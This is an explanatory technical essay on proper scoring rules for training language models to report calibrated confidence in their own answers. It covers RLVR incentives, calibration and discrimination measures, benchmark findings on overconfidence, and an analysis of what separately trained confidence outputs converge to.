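# Proper scoring rules for training language models to predict their own accuracy

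## The task: a model that states how likely its own answer is to be right

Large language models answer nearly every question they are asked, and their wrong answers read much like their right ones. Confidence estimation gives each answer an estimated probability of being correct. A user can then check the answers with low probabilities or send them to a stronger model.

Developers can train a model to state the probability that its answer is right, usually with a proper scoring rule. This is a formula for grading probability forecasts that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability. The mathematics is decades old, but applying it to a language model is less straightforward because the same network often produces both the answer and the forecast, so training that changes one may change the other.

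### One question from start to finish

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example of the task. The question, x, asks in what year the painter Jasper Johns commissioned the sculptor Richard Serra to make a splash piece. The model first writes that the two men were contemporaries in the early 1960s, so a date around 1961 is plausible. It then gives 1961 as its answer, y, and 75% as its confidence, c. The right answer is 1969, so a checker, usually a program that compares y with a stored solution, returns a correctness value, R, of 0. R would be 1 if the answer were right.

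A scoring rule S(c, R) turns the stated confidence c and the outcome R into a loss. Training methods that need a reward use −S(c, R) instead. One common rule, the Brier score, is the squared error (c − R)², which is about 0.56 here. Mei and colleagues then had a model look for flaws in the reasoning in a fresh session. Confidence in the same wrong answer fell to 20%, which reduced the loss to 0.04.

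A language model can answer the same question with 1961 on one run and 1969 on the next, because at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. The reasoning policy, π(y | x), is the part of the model's behaviour that turns a question into reasoning and an answer, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. The confidence output is the number c. Both can come from the same network, even from the same stretch of text, and much of the theory depends on whether training can change one without changing the other.

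### The chance of what, exactly?

Suppose the policy, given the Serra question a hundred times, answers 1961 sixty times, 1969 (the correct answer) thirty times and 1970 ten times (the counts are invented). Its expected accuracy on the question is 0.30. This quantity, also called the question-level success probability, is written p(x) and is the average of R over answers drawn from π(y | x). It depends on both the policy and the question, so if training makes the model better at art history, p(x) goes up and a confidence that was correct before training is now too low.

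A confidence output that comes before the answer can at best estimate p(x), the model's expected accuracy on question x. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) train ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The multiple-choice format makes the target easy to compute, since expected accuracy is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option.

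Once the model has answered, a predictor has more information. Let h be the information available to it, which may include the question, the reasoning and the answer. The answer-level success probability is then p(h) = Pr(R = 1 | h). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses similar notation.

The answer 1961 is wrong, so its objective probability of being right is 0. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, this probability is either 0 or 1 as soon as an answer exists. But a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain, and p(h) describes that situation. It depends on how often the answer is right across all the cases in which the predictor has the same information, for instance every date that rests on a rough biographical guess. If one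 in five of those dates is right, then 0.20 is the correct confidence for each of them, including 1961. A predictor with access to a chronology of Serra's work would have a different h and could correctly give 0.

As long as h includes the question, the average of p(h) over the policy's answers to x is p(x). In the invented Serra case, a predictor with no information beyond the question should give 0.30 to all hundred answers. A predictor that could recognise the right date should give 1 to the thirty correct answers and 0 to the other seventy, which also averages 0.30. Both sets of probabilities are correct given the information each predictor has, but only the second set helps in deciding which answers to believe.

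### Three forms of confidence output

The simplest way for a model to state its confidence is to write a number as text, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Damani and colleagues train a model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and finally a confidence, each in its own marked field. The model samples the number as ordinary tokens, like the rest of the response, so two runs can produce different numbers. Anyone can ask for this number, including users of commercial models who have no access to the network's internals.

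A developer can instead train a classifier, a second network that takes the question and the finished answer as input and returns one number. Damani and colleagues built one from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to compare with their own method. They say this approach takes a lot of computation because it requires training and running two large models.

A probe is much smaller. As a network processes text, it computes long vectors of intermediate values called activations. A linear probe takes the dot product of one such vector, t, and a trained weight vector, v, then uses the sigmoid function σ to map the result to a number between 0 and 1, so that c = σ(v · t). Yax and colleagues attach their probe at the end of the network and also train small additions to the network's weights so that the activations carry more of the information the probe uses.

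A probe and a written number can disagree about the same answer, so it matters which one a study uses. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models encode well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in their activations and their verbalized confidence along another. The two directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. A model can therefore write a poor confidence number even when its activations contain the information for a good one.

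"Confidence" can also mean the probability that a model assigned to its own tokens, or the agreement among its answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Neither is in itself an estimate of correctness. For example, a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence output is calibrated if, among the answers that get confidence c, a fraction c are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

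ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Calibration is a poor measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of this separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

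Ten answers are enough to show how the two measures differ. In this example, six are correct and four are wrong, and answers with equal confidence belong to the same group.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 for five (four correct), 0.4 for five (two correct) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 for the six correct, 0.7 for the four wrong | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

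If the model states 0.6 for every answer, all the answers fall into one group, whose accuracy and average confidence are both 0.6, so ECE is zero. But all 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are tied, so the stated confidence can't be used to identify the four wrong answers. In the last row, the ranking is perfect, but 0.7 is far too high for answers that are all wrong. The Brier score penalizes both faults, which is one reason to train on it rather than on ECE.

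Low calibration error can mislead with real models too. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee et al., 2025) tested o3 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Measured with a root-mean-square version of ECE, o3's error was 34%, against 83% for the older o1. Replacing o3's confidence values with uniformly random numbers gave an error of 36%. The stated values had spread over the whole range without becoming noticeably more informative.

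### Why a correct-or-not reward gives no reason to state doubt

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Most developers train them using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a question, the checker grades the answer, and the reward is R. Training then makes higher-reward responses more likely.

A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, it samples a group of responses and gives response i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and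 lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Under this reward, m is also an estimate of p(x), which some methods for training confidence use.

The RLVR reward does not depend on the stated confidence c. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct gets an average reward of 0.30 whether the model writes "1% sure" or "99% sure" next to it. Admitting ignorance gets no reward, so a guess with a 2% chance of success has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". Damani and colleagues make this argument, and their own RLVR model illustrates it. The model produced only reasoning and answers during training, and they asked it for a confidence afterwards. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, it was right 63% of the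 time, with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 each, the same figures it would have got by writing "100%" after every answer.

Penalising wrong answers removes part of the problem. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall, has a net score that rises with correct answers, falls equally with incorrect ones and does not penalise refusals. An answer with success probability p contributes p − (1 − p) on average, so guessing raises the expected score only if p is above one half. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. But a rule like this elicits only a decision to answer or refuse, so an answer doesn't show whether the model's chance of being right is 55% or 95%.

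RLVR also affects the confidence that researchers compute from token probabilities. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO, and this confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on a mathematics competition. Part of the explanation is that expected accuracy doesn't reward variety, so a policy that always produces the same correct response is optimal. A policy that alternates between two correct responses is equally good, so Ma and colleagues overstate the point when they claim that every optimal policy always produces the same response. But the reward does nothing to stop a policy from narrowing to one response.

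### How overconfident current models are

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three small open models, including Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong and right answers clustered at the same few high confidence values. They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR on mathematics. On eight mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.2% and its ECE fell from 34.4 to 31.5 percentage points. On eight benchmarks of general reasoning and factual knowledge, its accuracy fell from 45.4% to 43.9% and its ECE rose from 46.9 to 51.5 percentage points.

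Calibration on mathematics improved slightly, but only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. When nearly all groups of answers are overconfident, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence rose from about 94% to 96% on mathematics and from about 92% to 95% on the other benchmarks.

Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce overconfidence. Mei and colleagues tested four commercial reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, which often stated confidence above 85% when they were wrong. In the two models whose reasoning effort the researchers could vary, longer reasoning raised overall accuracy but also confidence in wrong answers.

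Stronger models have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but not closed it. Han and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 answered 8% of *Humanity's Last Exam* correctly, with an average confidence of 93%. The top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam now has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. The second-place model has lower accuracy, 46.5%, but a calibration error of only 20%, so a more accurate model is not always better calibrated.

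Not all models err in the same direction. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested fifteen commercial models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Five of them had worse Brier scores than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6, which tied for the best score at 0.103, was underconfident on all four types of question in the test. Training that only lowered its stated confidence would make its calibration worse.

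## Which scoring rules reward the true probability

Some models state too much confidence and others too little, so a training signal has to move the stated number towards the true probability from either side. Meteorologists had a similar problem with human forecasters. *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* (Norton, 2017) describes how rating systems led forecasters to report something other than their best judgement. A forecaster rated on exact hits did best to name the most probable temperature, while one rated on mean absolute error did best to name the median. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed that forecasters state probabilities and receive a squared-error penalty, which left them nothing to gain from "playing the system".

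### Proper and strictly proper rules

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence c. The loss is S(c, 1) with probability p and S(c, 0) with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is

L(c, p) = p·S(c, 1) + (1 − p)·S(c, 0)

A scoring rule is proper if no report c has a lower expected loss than the true probability p, so that L(p, p) ≤ L(c, p) for every p and c. It is strictly proper if every report other than p has a higher expected loss. Properness alone is a weak property, since even a constant score is proper, as Border remarks in his lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, and a constant score gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one report to another.

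This definition assumes that p stays fixed while c varies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956.

For the Brier score, the expected loss and its derivative with respect to c are

L(c, p) = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

dL/dc = −2p(1 − c) + 2(1 − p)c = 2(c − p)

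The derivative is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above it, so the expected loss has its only minimum at c = p. Rearranging the first line gives L(c, p) = p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The term p(1 − p) is the loss that remains even when c = p, and (c − p)² is the loss added by misreporting.

The log score is −log c if the answer is correct and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong. With natural logarithms, which all the figures below use,

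L(c, p) = −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c)

dL/dc = −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c) = (c − p) / (c(1 − c))

When c is strictly between 0 and 1, the denominator is positive, so the derivative again changes sign only at c = p. A report of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite expected loss unless p equals that report. The log score is therefore also strictly proper, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1952.

The spherical score is less familiar, but Damani and colleagues list it with the other two as a candidate for language models. Its loss is minus the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, divided by √(c² + (1 − c)²). Geometry shows where the expected loss is lowest, without a derivative. If we draw the truth as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow from the origin to (c, 1 − c), the expected loss is minus the length of the true arrow times the cosine of the angle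 between the two. This is lowest when the angle is zero, which happens only when c = p because both points lie on the line where the coordinates add up to 1.

### One concave function for each rule

A single argument covers these three proofs and every other proper rule. For a fixed report c, the graph of expected loss against the true probability p is a straight line from S(c, 0) at p = 0 to S(c, 1) at p = 1. Each possible report has its own line. Let H(p) be the height of the lowest line at p, which is the lowest expected loss attainable when the true probability is p. H is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, because it is the lower edge of a collection of straight lines. Under a proper rule, the line for report c touches H at p = c and never goes below it, so it is a tangent to H.

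The construction also works backwards. Take any concave function H with slope H′, draw the tangent at c, and read off its heights at the two ends:

S(c, 1) = H(c) + (1 − c)H′(c)

S(c, 0) = H(c) − cH′(c)

Averaging the two formulas with weights p and 1 − p gives an expected loss of H(c) + (p − c)H′(c), which is the height at p of the tangent to H at c. A tangent to a concave function never lies below the function, so the expected loss is at least H(p). Reporting p achieves H(p), so the rule is proper. If H has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point and the rule is strictly proper. For example, if H(c) = c(1 − c), the slope is 1 − 2c and the two formulas reduce to (1 − c)² and c², the Brier score.

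McCarthy published the correspondence in 1956 without a proof. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised it using convex analysis, and L. J. Savage published his own version the same year. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave the modern form, which covers forecasts of almost any kind of outcome. They treat scores as rewards, so H appears with its sign flipped, as a convex function. They also follow Brier in adding the squared errors for both outcomes, which makes their Brier score twice the one here.

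| Rule | Lowest expected loss H(p) | Weight −H″(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | p(1 − p) | 2 |
| Log | −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) | 1 / (p(1 − p)) |
| Spherical | −√(p² + (1 − p)²) | 1 / (p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2) |

For the log score, H is the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. In their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) call H the entropy for any rule.

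### Where on the scale a rule penalises error

The last column of the table, the weight w(p) = −H″(p), measures how sharply H bends at p. Differentiating the height of the tangent with respect to c gives

dL/dc = (c − p)·w(c)

The expected loss from reporting c therefore exceeds the expected loss from reporting the true probability p by the integral of (t − p)·w(t) from t = p to t = c. For small errors, this excess loss is approximately ½·w(p)·(c − p)².

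The weight also has a practical meaning, which Gneiting and Raftery take from a theorem Mark Schervish published in 1989. A user might accept an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a loss of t for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − t for rejecting a correct one. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p)t for accepting it and p(1 − t) for rejecting it, so accepting has the lower expected loss exactly when p is above t. A user who considers accepting a wrong answer nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one has a threshold of 0.9.

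Under some technical conditions, every proper rule equals the total loss to a population of such users plus a constant, where w(t) is the density of users at threshold t. For the Brier score, this density is uniform. For the log score, it rises towards both ends of the scale, from 4 at 0.5 to 101 at 0.99. For the spherical score, it peaks at about 2.8 in the middle and falls to 1 at the ends.

Suppose that p = 0.7 and the model states 0.9. Users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 accept an answer they should reject. The expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.25, an excess loss of 0.04. The expected log score rises from 0.611 to 0.765, an excess loss of about 0.154. The next table compares this error with an equally large one in the other direction.

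| Rule | Excess loss from stating 0.9 when p = 0.7 | Excess loss from stating 0.5 when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Log | 0.154 | 0.082 |
| Spherical | 0.033 | 0.054 |

Comparing the figures in one column is little help in judging which rule is stricter, because multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant doesn't change the best report. Comparisons within a row are more useful. The log score penalises the report of 0.9 nearly twice as much as the report of 0.5, because its weight climbs from 4.8 at 0.7 to 11.1 at 0.9. The spherical score penalises the report of 0.5 more. None of the three rules is biased against high confidence as such, since all are symmetric. At p = 0.3, for example, the log score penalises a report of 0.1 more than a report of 0.5.

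### Scores that fail

Absolute error, |c − R|, looks like a reasonable way to grade confidence. Its expected value is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c

The expected absolute error is a straight line in the stated confidence c, so its minimum is at 0 or 1 unless the true probability p is exactly one half. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.42 for stating the truth and only 0.30 for stating 1. A model that minimised this loss would write "100%" after every answer more likely right than wrong and "0%" after all the others. As with the forecasters, absolute error rewards stating the median, and the median of a set of zeros and ones is 1 when more than half of them are ones. Absolute error is safe only when the target is the probability itself, for example a success rate averaged over many attempts.

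A score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome has the same fault. Gneiting and Raftery call it the linear score and note that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". With two possible outcomes, it equals 1 − |c − R|, so maximizing it is the same as minimizing absolute error.

Squaring the error repairs the problem, and no other power does. With a loss of |c − R|ⁿ and n above 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

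c/(1 − c) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(n − 1))

At p = 0.7, the best report is 0.84 when the exponent n is 1.5 and 0.60 when n is 3. The best report equals p at every p only when n = 2. Norton finds the same sensitivity to the exponent in a philosophical argument that uses the Brier score to show that rational degrees of belief must be probabilities. The argument fails if the exponent is 2.01 or 1.99. He objects that the choice of rule already favours probabilities, but he considers it benign to tailor the rule this way when eliciting a forecast that everyone agrees is a probability.

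Some scores are proper but not strictly proper, such as the zero-one loss, which is 1 if the report and the outcome are on opposite sides of one half and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 1 all have an expected loss of 0.30. For this loss, H(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which forms two straight lines that meet at one half, so all the weight is at that point. Training a model on this loss would reward it only for reporting a probability on the same side of 50% as the true one.

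ECE has a different defect. It is calculated over a set of answers, whereas a scoring rule grades one answer at a time. A model can bring ECE to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as in the earlier example of ten answers. The equivalent in weather forecasting is the climatological forecast, which uses only the historical record for that place and date. Gneiting and Raftery observe that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning their probabilities are not concentrated enough to be informative.

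ECE becomes a worse training objective in small batches. If every answer has its own group, the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group is |R − c|. The batch's ECE is then the mean absolute error, which favours reports of 0 and 1.

Rescaling a proper rule can make it improper. Multiplying the loss by a fixed positive number keeps the rule proper, and so does adding an amount that depends only on R. However, weather services often publish skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. The divisor depends on the outcomes, so the same misreport is penalized more in some outcomes than in others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper for this reason, even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier version, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting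 becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

### Splitting the loss into calibration and discrimination

Unlike ECE, a strictly proper rule also gives a model a reason to separate right answers from wrong ones. To see how much of a loss comes from each source, let a(c) be the fraction correct among the answers with stated confidence c, and let ā be the overall accuracy. Waghmare and Ziegel give a decomposition that holds for any proper rule:

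average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average excess loss from stating c when the true frequency is a(c). Discrimination is the average excess loss from stating the overall accuracy ā every time when the true frequencies are a(c). Uncertainty is H(ā), the loss from stating ā every time. For the Brier score, the three terms are the average of (c − a(c))², the average of (a(c) − ā)², and ā(1 − ā).

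The ten answers from the earlier comparison of ECE and AUROC, six correct and four wrong, illustrate the decomposition. The three component columns are for the Brier score.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 0.8 for five (four correct), 0.4 for five (two correct) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.200 | 0.587 |
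| 0.9 for the six correct, 0.7 for the four wrong | 0.202 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.202 | 0.545 |

The lower two forecasts have almost the same Brier score, although one is perfectly calibrated and discriminates a little, while the other discriminates perfectly but loses nearly all of that advantage through poor calibration. The log score ranks them in the opposite order. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so a comparison of two models may depend on the choice of rule.

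The decomposition also helps in interpreting published improvements. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA, of which 0.233 was uncertainty and 0.137 was miscalibration, with no discrimination. Two classifiers that the researchers trained on this model's answers each reduced the score to 0.22. Writing "63%", the model's overall accuracy, after every answer would have reduced it to 0.233, so only about 0.01 of the 0.15 improvement requires distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

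Better discrimination requires information. In the invented Serra case, the predictor that uses only the question has an average Brier score of 0.21, and the one that identifies the correct date scores 0, although both are perfectly calibrated. Splitting a group of answers into subgroups with different success rates never raises the average of H, because H is concave, and it always lowers the loss if H is strictly concave, as it is for the Brier, log and spherical scores.

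### Choosing among strictly proper rules

Every strictly proper rule has the same optimum, c = p, so a model that could reach it on every answer would behave the same under any of these rules. Real models have limited capacity and data, so they fall short of the optimum on some answers, and the weight w determines which errors training reduces first. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore advise choosing a rule to suit the application.

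The Brier score limits the loss to 1 and the spherical score limits it to 0, but the log score is infinite if a model writes "100%" after a wrong answer, which models that state their confidence as text readily do. A developer can cap the reports at 1% and 99%, which limits the log score to about 4.6, but the score then can't reward a model for distinguishing a 99% chance from a 99.9% chance. An upper limit matters even more when a single reward trains both the answer and the confidence, because an unbounded penalty can give a wrong answer a higher reward than an uncertain one.

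The log score has an advantage where very high or very low probabilities matter. Suppose p is 0.99 and the model states 0.999, which understates the error rate by a factor of ten. The excess loss is 0.000081 under the Brier score and 0.014 under the log score. If the model instead states 0.509 when p is 0.5, an error of the same size, the excess Brier loss is unchanged, but the excess log loss is only about 0.00016, roughly 1/87 of its value at 0.99. A hospital that reviews only answers below 99% confidence would want a rule that heavily penalizes errors near that threshold. For someone choosing between two roughly equal options, the log score puts most of its weight on probabilities far from those that affect the choice.

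This sensitivity also makes the training signal noisier. Training uses a single R for each answer, because p is never observed. With p and c both at 0.99, the loss on one answer has a standard deviation of about 0.10 under the Brier score and 0.46 under the log score. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the negative of the loss, so rare, very large penalties can dominate an update.

The comparison is different for a classifier, which is trained using the derivative of the loss with respect to z, the number that the sigmoid function converts into c. For the log score this derivative is c − R, whose absolute value is never more than 1. For the Brier score it is 2(c − R)·c(1 − c), which is close to 0 when c is near 0 or 1. After a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.999, the derivative is 0.999 under the log score and 0.002 under the Brier score, so training with the Brier score corrects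 a confident mistake much more slowly.

Damani and colleagues trained one classifier on the log score and another on the Brier score, which allows a small comparison of the two rules. On HotpotQA the classifiers had the same Brier score, and the log-trained one was slightly better on ECE (0.07 against 0.09) and AUROC (0.66 against 0.65). On six datasets that neither was trained on, the log-trained classifier had a better average Brier score (0.27 against 0.32) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.58 against 0.60). Training on the Brier score did not produce a better Brier score in either test, though one pair of classifiers is weak evidence.

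## What a separately trained confidence output converges to

Under a strictly proper rule, the best report is the true probability. But when a model gives an answer and then a confidence, that probability could be either p(x), the model's expected accuracy on the question, or p(h), the chance that the answer it gave is right. Ma and colleagues prove a theorem about p(x) for their training method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which uses one reward for the reasoning and answer and another for the confidence that follows. The theorem is correct, but its published proof covers only a predictor that has no access to the answer, and the reward in the DCPO experiments does not meet the theorem's conditions.

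To distinguish the cases, suppose a policy responds to a question in one of two ways. 60% of the time, it writes out a full derivation and gives an answer of type A, which is right 90% of the time. Otherwise, it takes a shortcut and gives an answer of type B, which is right 40% of the time. A and B are types of answer rather than fixed strings, because even a full derivation sometimes contains a slip that the predictor can't detect. The answer-level probabilities p(h) are 0.90 and 0.40, and the expected accuracy p(x) is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

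### The theorem and a gap in its proof

Hold the policy fixed and choose the confidence output that minimises the expected loss under a strictly proper rule. According to the theorem, the result satisfies

E[c | x] = E[R | x] = p(x)

The left side is the average confidence over many responses to the same question. In the example, it should be 0.70.

Ma and colleagues argue that training makes the confidence c equal to p(x), the probability that R is 1 rather than 0 for a given question. Under a strictly proper rule, expected loss is lowest only at c = p(x). Training the confidence doesn't change the policy, so p(x) stays fixed while c moves towards it. By the end of training, the average of c also equals p(x).

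In DCPO, however, the model writes c after the answer, so it can state a high number after A and a low one after B, and c and R tend to rise and fall together. Ma and colleagues replace R with a coin toss that has probability p(x) and is independent of c, so they effectively consider only predictors that state the same number after every response. Stating 0.90 after A and 0.40 after B has a lower expected loss than stating 0.70 after both, which would be the best choice if their argument applied to DCPO.

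The proof also loosely describes a proper loss as one that reaches its minimum when the report c equals the outcome r. Absolute error fits that description but is improper. The argument requires the theorem's stronger condition that the rule is strictly proper.

Both faults are easy to repair. Take all the responses that look the same to the predictor, meaning that they share the same h. Among them R equals 1 with probability p(h), so the expected loss of stating c is L(c, p(h)), and strict properness puts its only minimum at c = p(h). If the model samples its confidence, its expected loss is an average of L(c, p(h)) over the sampled values, and the best it can do is to put all the probability on p(h). Provided the confidence output is flexible enough to give every h its own number, the total loss is lowest when c = p(h) everywhere. Now average over the policy's responses to the question:

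E[c | x] = E[p(h) | x] = p(x)

The second equality follows from the earlier rule that p(h) averages to p(x) when h includes the question. In the example, the average is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70, which matches the theorem, although the model never outputs 0.70.

The main step of this repair is the known result that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the only best forecast is the probability distribution of the outcome given what the forecaster knows. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove this in *The role of the information set for forecasting* for any real-valued quantity and any body of information, and apply it to financial risk.

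The equality is exact only if the model can state any number. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that, for a broad class of rewards, the best choice from a fixed list is either the nearest listed value above the true probability or the nearest one below it. This hardly matters on a scale with two decimals, but Wang and colleagues also test a format with the labels low, medium and high, which they count as 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Under the Brier score, the best labels in the example would be high after A and medium after B, which average 0.65.

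### Blind and sighted predictors

A blind predictor receives only the question, while a sighted predictor also receives the answer. Under the Brier score, the blind predictor outputs 0.70 every time and has an expected loss of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The sighted predictor has an expected loss of 0.09 after A and 0.24 after B, which averages 0.15. The reduction of 0.06 equals the variance of p(h) across the policy's responses.

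More information never raises the best predictor's loss, because H is concave. Holzmann and Eulert add that, under any strictly proper rule, the loss stays the same only if the extra information does not change the forecast. If A and B were each right 70% of the time, a predictor that saw the answer would also state 0.70, so seeing it would not lower the loss.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, between "capability calibration", which compares confidence with p(x), and "response calibration", which compares it with the correctness of one answer. They prove that the best response-level confidence is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which assumes a predictor that can grade the answer perfectly. A predictor that can tell A from B but cannot spot slips in a derivation falls between their two cases, and its best confidence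 is 0.90 or 0.40.

Yang and colleagues also relate the Brier losses for the two targets by splitting the expected Brier score into p(1 − p) and (c − p)². For the blind predictor in the example, the second term is 0, so its entire Brier score comes from randomness in the policy's answers. The split assumes one confidence per question, so it doesn't apply to the sighted predictor, where it would give a negative squared distance of 0.15 − 0.21.

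The best predictor for a developer depends on the decision. A user deciding whether to accept an answer of type B needs 0.40, and would be misled by 0.70. A system deciding how many answers to sample needs p(x) before it generates any. If samples are independent, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is 1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ, which is 0.99 for four attempts in the example. Yang and colleagues tested this use with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They compared a linear probe trained to estimate p(x) from the question with a perfect grade of one sampled answer, which gives little evidence about whether other answers will be right. For 64 attempts, the mean squared error of the predicted success rate was 0.013 with the probe and 0.154 with the perfect grade.

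Every optimal sighted predictor satisfies the theorem's equality on each question, but so do many bad ones. Suppose the model states 0.50 after A and 1.00 after B. Its average confidence is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.70, so the equality holds, but the model ranks the two types of answer in the wrong order and has an expected Brier score of 0.39.

A developer who trains only the average can therefore get poor individual numbers. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a method that trains the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers after writing a rationale. In one experiment, the researchers compared scoring the forecast after each rationale separately with scoring the average of the forecasts from four rationales. Separate scoring gave a lower Brier score for single forecasts in three of four comparisons. It also gave a lower score for the averaged forecast in all four, which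 the researchers had not expected.

### Single answers, groups and mixtures as targets

So far the confidence has been trained against R, the correctness of the answer it accompanies. R is a noisy target, since a derivation that warrants a confidence of 0.90 still gets a 0 one time in ten. GRPO already samples a group of responses to each question, so the confidence can instead be trained, with little extra computation, against the group's accuracy, q, which is the fraction of those responses that are correct. Ma and colleagues prove that q equals p(x) on average and that its variance is the variance of R divided by the group size. In the example, the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.026 with groups of eight, the size they use.

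Their preferred target mixes the two:

t = λq + (1 − λ)R

They set λ to 0.5. If the group is large enough for q to be 0.70, a right answer gets a target of 0.85 and a wrong one gets 0.35. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the target's average, which is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80 after A and 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55 after B. The next table gives a sighted predictor's optimum for each target, calculated from the invented example with q at exactly 0.70.

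| Target, scored by squared error | After A | After B | Average confidence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the single answer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.150 |
| Group accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| Equal mix | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.165 |

All three targets give the right average confidence for the question, but only single-answer correctness gives the right confidence for each answer. Training on group accuracy makes a predictor that can see the answer behave almost like one that sees only the question. With groups of eight, the answer still slightly changes the optimal prediction, which is 0.725 after A and 0.6625 after B, because each response counts towards its own group's accuracy.

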